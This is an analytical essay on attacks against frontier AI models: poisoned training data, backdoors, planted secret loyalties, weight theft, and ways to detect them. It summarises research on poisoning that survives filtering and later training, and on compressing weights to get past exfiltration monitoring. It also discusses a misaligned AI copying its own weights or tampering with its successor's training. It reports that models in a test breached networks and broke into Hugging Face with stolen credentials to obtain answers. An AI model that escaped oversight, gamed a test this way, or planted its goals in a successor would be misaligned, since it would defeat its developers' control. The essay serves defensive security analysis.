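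Souly and colleagues left open whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training and whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since investigated both questions on a small scale in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker.

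The backdoor survived. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of the test prompts, compared with 52% for the middle-sized agent and 13% for the smallest. With the other kind, the largest agent's rate was about 10%. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and their ordinary test scores were close to those of unpoisoned models.

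Those results required about 100 million poisoned tokens. When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned data to 2,500 documents, or about half a million tokens, the agent issued the command on just 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. The 250 documents contained slightly less text but had a far stronger effect. The comparison is rough because the smaller test was a single training run with the less effective trigger, and the two studies measured success differently. It is still evidence against assuming that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor. However, the attack grew stronger with every increase in model size, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, although they could not afford to test this.

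### Corrupting private post-training data

This route usually requires an insider or an intruder with similar access. But developers often buy training examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, and some improve their models using customers' ratings, which a coordinated group could try to skew.

An insider can study the developer's filters and write data that passes them, while someone posting on the internet has to guess what will pass. Banerjee and Aarne also think it likely that developers vet these datasets less strictly, since companies expect attacks through the public internet but may underestimate the threat from their own staff. There is also less subsequent training to undo the change. Souly and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning data of an open model with 8 billion parameters so that it would comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger.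 Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Data poisoning is most likely to fail when the poisoned examples openly show the trigger and the bad behaviour, because a filter or reviewer can recognise them. More recent methods avoid this. The poisoned data in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) survived 11 defences applied to the dataset, including having another model paraphrase every example. Defenders could not filter out the poison even when they knew exactly how it had been added. The method can also plant behaviour that depends on a password. But according to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the main demonstration made models fond of the United Kingdom, which is much less than making them work covertly for it.

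### Why training data ranks highest

Banerjee and Aarne rank the routes mainly by how hard they are to notice and how much access they require. Corrupted training data comes first because it leaves no obvious trace in the finished model and because an attacker who corrupts public data doesn't have to break in. Replacement comes next because signed checkpoints are a promising remedy. Crude edits come last because developers already record the model's error on held-out text at each checkpoint, where the damage would show.

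This order is reasonable for a developer that checks its deployed files. For one that doesn't, Forethought ranks replacement first, at least where the aim is a secret loyalty. The two rankings are compatible because attackers differ in their access. An outsider may only be able to tamper with public data, and will have to accept a crude, uncertain result, while someone with access to the deployment servers can install a carefully tested model in one step. A developer can also change the order fairly easily by verifying its files, which is a much more settled problem than proving that trillions of tokens are harmless.

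### From damage to loyalty

The possible results of tampering range roughly from those that are easiest to produce to those that require the most control over what the model learns.

| Outcome | What researchers have demonstrated | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded ability | Crude edits that quickly damage a model | Sabotage that harms real work while test scores stay normal |
| Steady bias | Fondness for a chosen country, through poisoned fine-tuning data | A deliberate attack through public data that gives a released model a meaningful political slant |
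| Triggered backdoor | Fixed behaviours in small and medium-sized models, by editing weights and by poisoning either stage of training | Sabotage that adapts to each situation, planted in a frontier model through public data |
| Secret loyalty | Narrow loyalties in open models of up to 32 billion parameters | A model that decides for itself when and how to serve its principal, and keeps doing so across later versions |

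There is little evidence of deliberate bias attacks on real products. Banerjee looked for a successful bias attack through pre-training data and concluded that there do not appear to have been any. The evidence for backdoors is somewhat stronger, because at least one released model seems to have acquired a working trigger by accident from public posts.

A backdoor's designer has to trade reach against secrecy. A coding assistant that wrote flawed code for every American project could do enormous damage, but Banerjee thinks testing before release would quite plausibly expose it. A backdoor that responds only to one obscure variable name is easier to hide but affects only code that contains that name. An attacker who can already insert the name into a particular organisation's code could still use it for a targeted operation. A secret loyalty is attractive partly because it would escape this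 trade-off, since the model could use its own judgement to act only where it mattered and nobody was likely to notice.

### Obstacles to a lasting secret loyalty

Training often teaches a model something broader than its trainer intended. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 individually harmless facts that matched Hitler's biography, and it adopted a broadly malicious persona. An attacker trying to make a model loyal to one head of state might end up with one that favours authoritarian governments in general, which would be less useful to the attacker and much easier to detect.

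Lamerton and Roger saw a mild form of unintended generalisation when they trained one model only on examples of the loyal behaviour, with none showing when to refrain. The model favoured the wrong politician in 19% of the relevant tests, mostly politicians who resembled the intended one. It also showed the loyal behaviour in 22% of the conversations where the user had not expressed the extreme views that were supposed to activate it. In the model of the same size trained on both kinds of example, these rates were 0% and 1.5%. Unintended generalisation is therefore an obstacle, but an attacker who controls the fine-tuning data can largely overcome it when the loyalty is narrow.

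Someone who can only post text online is in a worse position, because they can't see what the model has learned and correct it. Banerjee and Aarne say it is unclear whether poisoned pre-training data could instil a sophisticated loyalty, because this may require precise changes that an indirect method like this can't deliver. The amount of data needed is another difficulty. When Lamerton and Roger diluted their poisoned examples with ordinary conversations, the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the relevant tests, even when only about 3% of the data was poisoned. But they held the number of times the model saw a poisoned example constant, at around 48,000. An insider might slip that much into a private dataset, but getting it through a public crawl and later filters would be harder, and a loyalty that covers many situations would presumably need more.

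Later training may erode whatever the attacker installed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a developer unknowingly builds a coding agent on a model that already contains a backdoor. At first, the backdoor worked every time. After fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks, it worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of tests on models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The developer then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. This barely changed the figures, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%.

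Losing at least four-fifths of a backdoor's reliability would be a serious setback for most attackers, but a 7% success rate may be enough for one who can try the trigger many times. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to last, and one of these still worked in 76% of tests after both stages. Banerjee cites earlier work at Anthropic in which backdoors survived standard safety training. Neither developers nor attackers can therefore be sure whether a backdoor will survive routine training.

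All of these persistence tests used fixed responses to a trigger. Hu and colleagues consider it an open question whether behaviour that a model cannot simply memorise would be as persistent. A broad secret loyalty is behaviour of that kind. An attacker could wait until the end of training to avoid erosion, but companies keep updating their models after release, and those updates may still erode the behaviour.

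This obstacle could shrink as AI systems take over more of AI research. Forethought expects data poisoning to become potentially catastrophic once models match human experts at that research. A loyal model that helped train its successor could restore the loyalty if training removed it, so the loyalty would not need to survive every later round.

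## What attackers gain from each attack

The value of stealing a model's weights depends mainly on how much better the model is than any the attacker could get without stealing, while the value of tampering with them depends on who relies on the model.

### What a stolen copy offers

A thief can train away a stolen model's refusals and run it where nobody monitors its use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that the thief could also pass the unrestricted version on to many people. A theft by one state could then give the model to groups that could never have stolen it themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that such actors would not face the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that give companies a reason to release models safely.

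The best target for theft may be a model that the developer uses internally but hasn't released. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, imagines an internal OpenAI model that makes AI research five times faster. A country that had fallen behind could steal it, speed up its own research and perhaps overtake the leader. The gain would probably be less than fivefold, since it also depends on having enough computers to run many copies of the model and test their ideas, but nobody can buy this advantage. Thiergart and colleagues expect it to matter more over time. They argue that as a laboratory gets close to automating its research, its models' economic value comes more from doing that research and less from serving customers.

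An unreleased model may well be worth stealing even without this effect on AI research, though Banerjee suspects it might not be. According to Faisal, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a significant threat to cryptographic systems, and that adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. If an unreleased model contributed to those discoveries, a spy agency with a stolen copy might be able to repeat them.

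Stolen weights are less useful for building the next model, because they reveal the architecture but not the training methods. Banerjee allows for an exception if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, because the thief could then ask the model about them. A commenter on the essay doubted that current frontier models could answer such questions. What the weights reveal may not matter much in practice, since Banerjee thinks anyone able to steal them has probably taken many of the company's other secrets too.

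A thief could also sell the copy. Banerjee suggests that a government might pay $100 million or more, but doubts that stolen weights have much financial value.

### What limits the value of a copy

Limited computing power restricts some uses of a stolen model far more than others. At RAND's 2024 estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, generating a trillion tokens would cost under $5 million, a trivial sum for a state that wants help with a weapon or with sifting intercepted messages. But the estimate assumes an efficient data centre, and a group without one might be unable to run the model at all. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, puts a trillion-parameter model at a few terabytes, and running something that size takes many specialised chips. Selling access to the public is harder still. Russia, for example, lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices,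 according to Banerjee.

Stolen models also go out of date. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says that whether this makes them less valuable depends on the thief's purpose. A country competing for economic growth should care that better models will soon arrive, although theft might still put it years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Someone who wants to do something terrible with a model needs only one that is good enough, and the release of a better model a few months later does not make the stolen one less dangerous.

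The claim that theft could save years, which *AI Security Priorities* also makes, is hard to reconcile with the quality of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The newest estimate of their lag behind closed models covers hacking and comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its *Open-weight models* page (October 2026) reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI institute put the lag in hacking at four to seven months.

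A state that can download an open model about half a year behind the frontier gains about half a year by stealing a released closed model, plus whatever the open models lack. Criminals may have even less need for a stolen model. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. These estimates compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. A thief who took an unreleased model would gain a longer lead, and nobody outside the company can measure how much longer.

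Rivals can also avoid a break-in by using distillation. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese laboratories had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. In September 2026, US agencies warned that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese AI companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

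Distillation produces an inferior model. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, says that foreign companies use it to make models that are similar to American ones and sell for less, but lack their full abilities, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Brundage also expects that attackers will still want the actual weights in some cases. The strongest case is an unreleased model, which outsiders cannot distill because they cannot send it questions.

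### The record of confirmed theft

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier company's closed weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no known case of weight theft as of December 2025, though it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. RAND counted the leaks of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model, but these differ from the theft of closed weights because both developers had given the weights to outsiders, and someone passed them on. Faisal's December 2026 account of the *Financial Times* report on weak security at OpenAI and Anthropic still described theft as something that could happen.

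This is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. A state that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know. According to Faisal, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that the company's current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer was secure against these attackers.

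The record is better evidence that nobody has openly used a stolen frontier model than that nobody has stolen one. Banerjee notes that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret passphrase and then try the phrase on any suspicious service. A thief who published the model or sold access to it would risk exposure, so states would probably keep a stolen model for their own use. Distillation may also partly explain the lack of thefts, because companies that can get much of what they want through ordinary accounts have less need to steal the weights.

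### Why tampering gains value as people rely on a model

An attacker who wants to influence a government now has models to target. Banerjee and Aarne worry about intelligence analysts whose AI systems consistently underestimate an adversary, and policymakers whose briefings are biased towards a foreign power's interests. They cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Contract values are a poor measure of how much anyone depends on a model, though, and these predate the current generation of models.

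Tampering with a coding agent could let attackers put flaws in many programs at once. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented story set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives have spent billions on finding flaws in thousands of separate programs, but defenders quickly repaired many of them. The operatives turn to a coding agent instead, because a few such agents now write most new software and corrupting one can put flaws in a large share of it. When Banerjee and Aarne wrote the report, AI was producing 25–30% of new code at major technology companies.

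Tampering may gain an attacker the most when the model is used for AI research. A tampered model that helps build its successor could slow the work or try to pass the attacker's influence on to the new model. A stolen copy, in contrast, starts to fall behind newer models as soon as the thief takes it. But the tamperer may never benefit, because later training may erode the change or the developer may retire the model too soon.

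Tamperers also can't choose who adopts a model. If someone poisons public data this year, the developer may discard the resulting model, or the intended victim may switch to a competitor's model. Banerjee and Aarne accept that sabotage of AI models is unlikely while AI is not yet central to making weapons, but they expect states to become more interested as that changes. Growing reliance on AI makes tampering more valuable, but theft also becomes more valuable as models become more capable, so the trend does not by itself favour either attack.

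### Six kinds of attacker

Banerjee and Aarne profile four likely tamperers: states, insiders, misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended) and terrorist groups. The table adds criminals, separates company leaders from other employees, and covers theft as well as tampering.

| Attacker | Attack | Payoff | Main costs and obstacles | If caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
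| Rival state | Theft | Abilities it lacks, especially from unreleased models | Break-in; chips to run the model | Diplomatic costs, sanctions |
| Rival state | Tampering | Spying, sabotage, slowing a competitor | Long preparation, uncertain result | As for theft, with more risk of retaliation |
| Criminal group | Theft | Ransom or sale | Few buyers; good free models | Prosecution |
| Criminal group | Tampering | Fraud, extortion, a way into victims' systems | Slow and uncertain compared with ordinary crime | Prosecution |
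| Employee | Theft | Payment, or publication for a cause | Getting a huge file past monitoring | Prosecution for stealing trade secrets |
| Employee | Tampering | Serving a foreign state, a cause or a grudge | Getting past colleagues and data checks | Prosecution under partly untested law |
| Company leader | Theft | Little, since leaders already control the model | Few practical obstacles | Dismissal, lawsuits, prosecution |
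| Company leader | Tampering | A model that secretly serves them | Silence or cooperation of technical staff | Dismissal, lawsuits, prosecution |
| Terrorist group | Theft | Help with weapons, without refusals | Break-in and hardware mostly out of reach | Military retaliation, prosecution |
| Terrorist group | Tampering | Propaganda, failures in military systems | Limited mainly to crude data poisoning | Military retaliation, prosecution |
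| Misaligned AI | Theft of its own weights | Operating without supervision | Finding computers to run on | Retraining or shutdown of the original |
| Misaligned AI | Tampering | A successor that shares its goals | Checks on the successor's training | Retraining or shutdown |

Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely to tamper with models, because they have the money, the skill and a history of similar operations. The better attack for a state depends on its own AI capabilities. A country with capable laboratories and a reasonable supply of chips can use a stolen model to catch up. A country without them gains less from theft but can still tamper, because the tampered model runs on the victim's computers. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that if North Korea learned that the US government was using AI agents to speed up its bureaucracy, it would have a strong incentive to put backdoors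 in them. The country with the best models has little to gain from stealing others' models, but it might tamper with them to hold its rivals back.

States have limits too. They have a limited number of undisclosed software flaws to exploit and may not want to use them on an AI company when other targets matter more. Banerjee adds that a thief may get only one chance, because developers would tighten security after a known theft. Governments also tend to tolerate spying more than sabotage, so a state that damaged a hospital network through a subverted model would probably face a harsher response than one that copied a model's weights.

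### Whether criminals have little to gain

Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of likely tamperers. They argue that compromising a model takes too much skill for the return, and pays badly compared with stealing weights, stealing other data or holding a company's files to ransom. The one exception they discuss is market manipulation. If investment funds rely on language models for trading advice, an attacker could make a model overrate certain shares, buy them before the biased advice spreads, and sell at a profit. Banerjee and Aarne think the obstacles are too great, because nobody can predict how far a model's advice will move a market, the purchases have to coincide with the attack, and regulators look for unusual trades.

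Recent thefts from an AI company fit their view. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports two break-ins at Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers. In the first, a well-known criminal group took account details, billing information and access credentials. In the second, hackers reached development machines, ran their own program on them, and obtained billing records and datasets, among other things. Criminals can use or sell credentials within hours, whereas poisoned training data may take months to reach a released model.

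The comparison with weight theft supports the argument less, because Banerjee's own essay expresses doubt that stolen weights are worth much money. A gang could not undercut the developer's prices, and few customers would pay for a model only months ahead of a free one. Its best option might be to extort the developer by threatening to publish the weights. Extortion could also work with tampering, perhaps with less effort. A gang that showed it had slipped some poisoned examples into a dataset could claim to have planted others, and the developer would struggle to prove it had not.

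Criminals may also find tampering more profitable as models take on more tasks. A corrupted coding agent could give them a way into one company's network, and an agent with authority over payments could misdirect a few payments, so they would not have to move a stock market to profit. Today most gangs would still do better to trick an employee into revealing a password. Banerjee and Aarne are probably right about elaborate attacks on frontier models in 2026, but their claim is less reliable as a forecast.

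### Employees and company leaders

Employees already have some of the access that outsiders would have to gain. An employee might copy the weights for money or for a foreign intelligence service, or publish them out of a belief that all AI should be open. Publication would end the developer's advantage over everyone at once. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish stolen weights, because revealing that they had stolen an American model would harm them diplomatically, but someone acting out of conviction may not care about that.

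Tampering suits an employee who wants to do harm without leaving the company. Banerjee and Aarne consider insider attacks moderately likely. They warn against focusing only on senior staff, because junior researchers work directly with training data and weights and attract less attention.

Theft and tampering may carry different legal risks. Copying a company's most valuable secret to sell it is a familiar crime. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies to tampering on behalf of a foreign government. In other cases, they expect prosecutors to rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they know of no court ruling on whether it covers employees who subvert a model using access the company gave them. An employee who knows the law might see tampering as slightly safer than theft, although the company could still sue.

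Company leaders have little reason to steal a model they already control, but they could use a secret loyalty to gain power far beyond the company. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

The Volkswagen emissions fraud, one of their historical comparisons, is closer to a backdoor than they point out. Software in Volkswagen's cars recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The deception lasted for years, and the company agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle US claims over one group of its cars. The case suggests large penalties do not reliably deter people who expect to pass the tests. It also shows that people inside a respected company can hide such behaviour in a product used by millions.

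### Terrorist groups and misaligned AI systems

Terrorist groups could use a model that helps with weapons and never refuses, but they are poorly placed to steal one. They are more likely to use weights that someone else has stolen and published, or to settle for an open model. Banerjee and Aarne think these groups are moderately likely to attempt tampering, either to spread sympathy for their cause or to make military systems fail, but less likely than states to succeed. Small budgets and limited skills push them towards crude poisoning of public data. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI systems that are good at hacking to make these groups more capable. The threat of retaliation may do little to deter a group that is already at war.

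A misaligned AI system could be both the attacker and the target. It might copy its own weights to computers its developer does not monitor, which researchers call self-exfiltration, or interfere with the training of its successor. Thiergart and colleagues treat self-exfiltration and sabotage of research as insider threats, and say that the defences against them overlap substantially with the defences against states.

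An AI model pursuing its own goals may gain more from tampering with its successor's weights than from stealing its own. A model that escapes has to find a large number of chips, keep them running and avoid discovery, while the developer goes on to build better models. A model that shaped its successor would have that successor working towards the same goals in the developer's own data centres.

Banerjee and Aarne doubted that current models could attempt this, but some of the necessary skills have since appeared. In July 2026, KQED reports, OpenAI models taking a test found a previously unknown flaw in one of the company's services, moved from machine to machine through its research network and reached the internet. They then broke into the AI company Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials, because they had inferred that it might hold the answers. The models acted to pass the test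 and showed no sign of trying to influence their successors. But developers can no longer assume that their models can't break into computers, and a system with longer-term goals could use the same skills.

### What states have done before

Earlier operations against other targets are the best evidence of how states choose between spying and sabotage. In Stuxnet, the United States and Israel used malware to make centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant run at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Analysts have estimated that it destroyed around 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced. Brundage cites reports that the operation cost about $1 billion, or about $1 million per centrifuge. A government evidently thought it worth paying that much to delay a rival's programme, even though the delay was temporary. Brundage also expects training a frontier model to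 cost more than Stuxnet, so stealing one for the same amount would look like good value.

Around 2000, in Operation Merlin, the CIA had a Russian engineer give Iran deliberately flawed blueprints for part of a nuclear weapon, hoping that Iranian scientists would waste years on them. The journalist James Risen, who revealed the operation in *State of War* (2006), wrote that the engineer spotted a flaw and hinted at it in an accompanying letter, so Iran may have learned more from the sound parts of the design than it lost through the flawed ones. The US government disputed this account. The operation suggests that sabotage can help its victims, who may keep what works and repair what doesn't. It also suggests a risk for thieves, since a developer or its government could leave a doctored model where a rival was likely to steal it.

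The SolarWinds attack combined tampering with espionage. From 2019, hackers whom investigators linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service altered the software updates SolarWinds sent its customers. In Nevo's account, about 18,000 organisations installed the backdoor. The hackers chose just over 200 of them for further attack, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the US Treasury. The malware stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting the hackers, and then copied emails, documents and security certificates. The hackers had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them.

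A subverted AI model could reach many organisations through a product they trusted, as the SolarWinds malware did. The SolarWinds hackers had to direct the malware at each of their 200 targets by hand. A model with a secret loyalty could in principle choose the targets and do the work itself, so human labour would no longer limit the operation.

### What a count of operations can show

Datasets of cyber operations suggest that states spy much more often than they destroy. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen, 2019) counts 272 operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. About half were espionage and about a third were disruption, such as knocking a website offline. Only around one in eight were meant to degrade a target's capabilities, as Stuxnet was.

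States will not necessarily prefer weight theft to tampering by the same margin, because the dataset sorts operations by the attacker's purpose rather than by method. SolarWinds belongs under espionage even though it depended on altering a product, and so would a backdoor that made an AI assistant leak documents. Purpose can also be hard to determine. A joint advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners describes Chinese state-sponsored hackers seeking long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world. The advisory links this access to espionage, but it could also support sabotage in a war.

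Any such count also misses operations that nobody has discovered, and successful sabotage can look like bad luck. When Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's engineers saw the machines failing but didn't know why. The malware became public in 2010 only because it had spread to computers outside Natanz and a security company examined it. Triton, malware that hackers installed in the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant, was discovered after it accidentally shut the plant down. Both were found because something went wrong for the attackers, so the count may leave out operations that went smoothly. Sabotage of an AI model would be even easier to mistake for an accident, because training runs often produce disappointing results for innocent reasons.

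But successful espionage also stays hidden, and it usually breaks nothing that would make a victim investigate. On Valeriano and Jensen's figures, destructive operations would be as common as espionage only if states had concealed about three of them for every one that became known, and had concealed no espionage at all. That seems unlikely. Because some sabotage may go unrecorded, its true share is uncertain and could well be higher than the recorded one. But this possibility doesn't show that secret sabotage is common, since the record would look the same if there were none.

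### Speed, intensity and control

States may also sabotage less often because it is hard to do well. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that hackers who secretly turn a system against its owner face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. They have to find weaknesses in something they did not build and avoid discovery while they prepare. If they hurry or aim for a larger effect, they are more likely to make mistakes, get caught or cause unintended damage. Maschmeyer tested the argument on Russian operations against Ukraine. In one of them, the 2017 NotPetya attack, malware that entered through Ukrainian tax software spread around the world and also hit Russian companies.

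Most tampering with AI models involves a trade-off. Poisoning public data is slow and hard to control, while replacing the weight file is quicker, but only after the attacker has broken in. With either method, a backdoor that acts more often does more damage but is easier for testers to find. Theft largely avoids the trade-off because a thief who has a copy of the weights does not need the victim's systems to behave in any particular way.

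A reliable secret loyalty would be an exception, because the model could judge when to act. So far researchers have produced only narrow loyalties, and an attacker who planted a broader one could not be sure how the model would interpret its instructions. Until broad loyalties become reliable, a state that wants a dependable benefit has more reason to steal a model than to tamper with one, unless it mainly wants to slow a rival or lacks the computers to use a stolen model.

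## How each attack can be detected

Anyone who steals a frontier model over a network has to move a very large file past the developer's monitoring. A two-terabyte file takes about 4.4 hours to transfer at one gigabit a second, but about 5.5 years if the developer limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day.

Poisoned text is far smaller than a frontier model's weights. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor held about 420,000 tokens. At roughly four characters a token, that is less than two megabytes, or about a millionth of the size of the weights. The documents move from the public internet into the training data, so an outbound limit, which caps how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights, does not stop them. An inbound limit would not help either, because a developer has to bring in terabytes of text to train a model.

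Direct tampering also needs little outgoing data. An intruder who edits the weights in the developer's storage only has to send in instructions and learn whether they worked. Replacing the whole file may mean bringing in terabytes, which a developer might notice, but a limit on outgoing data would not detect it. Such a limit hinders tampering only if the plan depends on stealing a copy first and retraining it elsewhere.

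### Time as a way of catching thieves

A limit on outbound data helps detection only by making the theft take longer, which gives the developer more chances to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) gives a formula for this effect. If the developer has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, and the theft takes T days, the thief escapes notice with probability (1 − p)^T.

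Brown and colleagues assume that a developer has a 0.1% chance of detecting a theft each day, though they say the true value depends heavily on the situation. At that rate, a theft lasting 2,000 days would go unnoticed about 14% of the time. A developer with a 1% chance each day would almost certainly catch it. At either rate, a developer would be unlikely to catch a thief who needed only an afternoon. As Brown and colleagues acknowledge, the formula doesn't account for the possibility that a thief who moves data faster is also easier to spot.

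The 4.4-hour and 5.5-year figures apply only if the thief copies the file at full size. Companies already compress models to run them cheaply, but a thief can compress much further because they can afford to retrain the damaged copy afterwards. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters about sixteenfold and retrained it briefly, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Sixteenfold compression would cut the 5.5 years to 125 days and raise the thief's chance of escaping notice from 14% to 88%.

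The upper estimate is hundredfold compression, which would leave just 20 days, but the evidence for it is much thinner. A 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 70.5% to 48.5% on the same test after only about tenfold compression, though it received far less retraining. The experiments on a 70-billion-parameter model measured how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals but did not fully test whether the model still worked. Defenders should not count on having 5.5 years, but nobody has yet shown that a frontier model would survive the compression needed to shorten that to 20 days.

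### Checking replies for hidden data

A developer cannot block all outgoing data, because the model has to answer its customers. An intruder who controlled the server could therefore hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a method for limiting how much could leak this way.

Their method relies on being able to reproduce a model's replies. A model chooses each token partly by chance, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so the same request and seed should produce the same choices. The developer logs every request and reply with its seed. A separate, well-protected server then randomly samples these records and works out what the genuine model would have written. This takes less computation than writing the replies did, because the checking server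 can process a whole reply at once, whereas the original server had to produce it token by token.

The two versions will not always match, even on an honest server. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may depend on how busy the machine is. In the experiments, this left the choice of token open at about 2% of positions. A thief trying to pass the check can hide information only in these open choices. If the checking server would accept any of n tokens at a position, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ n bits, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two. Without any check, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 could carry nearly 17 bits. Adding up these limits over a whole reply gives the most that the reply can leak, however the thief encodes the data.

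Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They used 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and limited replies to 500 tokens. On the largest model, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long. In their example, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

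The stated aim is to stretch covert theft from minutes and hours to days and years. Whether it reaches years depends on how long the theft would take without the slowdown. A 200-fold slowdown turns two days into more than a year, but it turns the 4.4 hours of the opening example into about 37 days. The calculation also assumes the weights can't be compressed. If sixteenfold compression works on a frontier model, a theft slowed from one day to 200 days would take less than two weeks. That still gives a security team much more time to notice and respond than a single day would.

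The number of false alarms is unclear because Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 0.01 in one place and as 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to individual tokens, checking a billion tokens would produce up to 10 million false alarms at the first rate and 100,000 at the second. Developers would have to combine the results by customer or by machine before anyone could act on them, and the proposal leaves open how.

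The method also works only if the intruder has not compromised the checking server or the logs, cannot predict which replies the server will check, and has no other way to get data out. It would not detect an employee who carries the weights out on a storage device, or an intruder who copies them from a research cluster.

### After the copy has gone

If nobody notices the transfer, the developer can't detect the theft by examining its own model. The evidence is in old logs and in the copy itself. Besides trying a secret passphrase on a suspicious service, a developer could look for a forensic watermark. Brown and colleagues tested one by very slightly changing some of the weights in one layer of a model so that together they encoded a 128-bit label, long enough to record when and where the developer held that copy. Adding the label took a tenth of a second. They then trained the model further,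 as a thief might, and could still read the label without errors.

The paper does not test the watermark against someone trying to remove it. Reading the watermark also requires the stolen file, and a state that keeps the copy in its own data centre will not hand it over. The watermark is more useful when someone publishes the weights, because it could tell the developer which copy leaked and where to look for the thief.

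### Comparing a model with a clean reference

A change to a finished file is the easiest kind of tampering to detect, provided there is a genuine checksum to check the file against. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a checksum supplied with a malicious model shows that the download arrived intact, not that the model behaves well. Someone who downloads a model therefore needs to get the checksum from a source that an attacker could not also have changed.

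Rinberg and colleagues' method for detecting weight theft should also help detect tampering. If an attacker has swapped the model on a server, or altered it in memory after the server checked the file, the server's replies will start to differ from those of the clean model on the checking server. A backdoor that stays inactive in the sampled replies might still go undetected. If the corruption entered through the training data, the model on the checking server contains it too, so the replies will match.

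Checksums cannot detect tampering while training is still changing the weights, but a developer could rerun the training between two checkpoints and compare the results. Rounding differences would probably prevent an exact match, so the developer would have to decide how large a difference is suspicious. A rerun could reveal that an intruder had altered the weights between the checkpoints, but it would miss poisoned data because training on the same data would reproduce the backdoor.

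### Screening the data

Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining filters for poisoned content with auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. They note that finding a small amount of poison by sampling gets harder as datasets grow.

Poisoned documents are hard to find by sampling the training data. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, that would be 260 million documents, of which 250, or about one in a million, were poisoned. Inspectors would have to read around 3 million randomly chosen documents to have a 95% chance of seeing even one poisoned document, and they would then have to recognise it.

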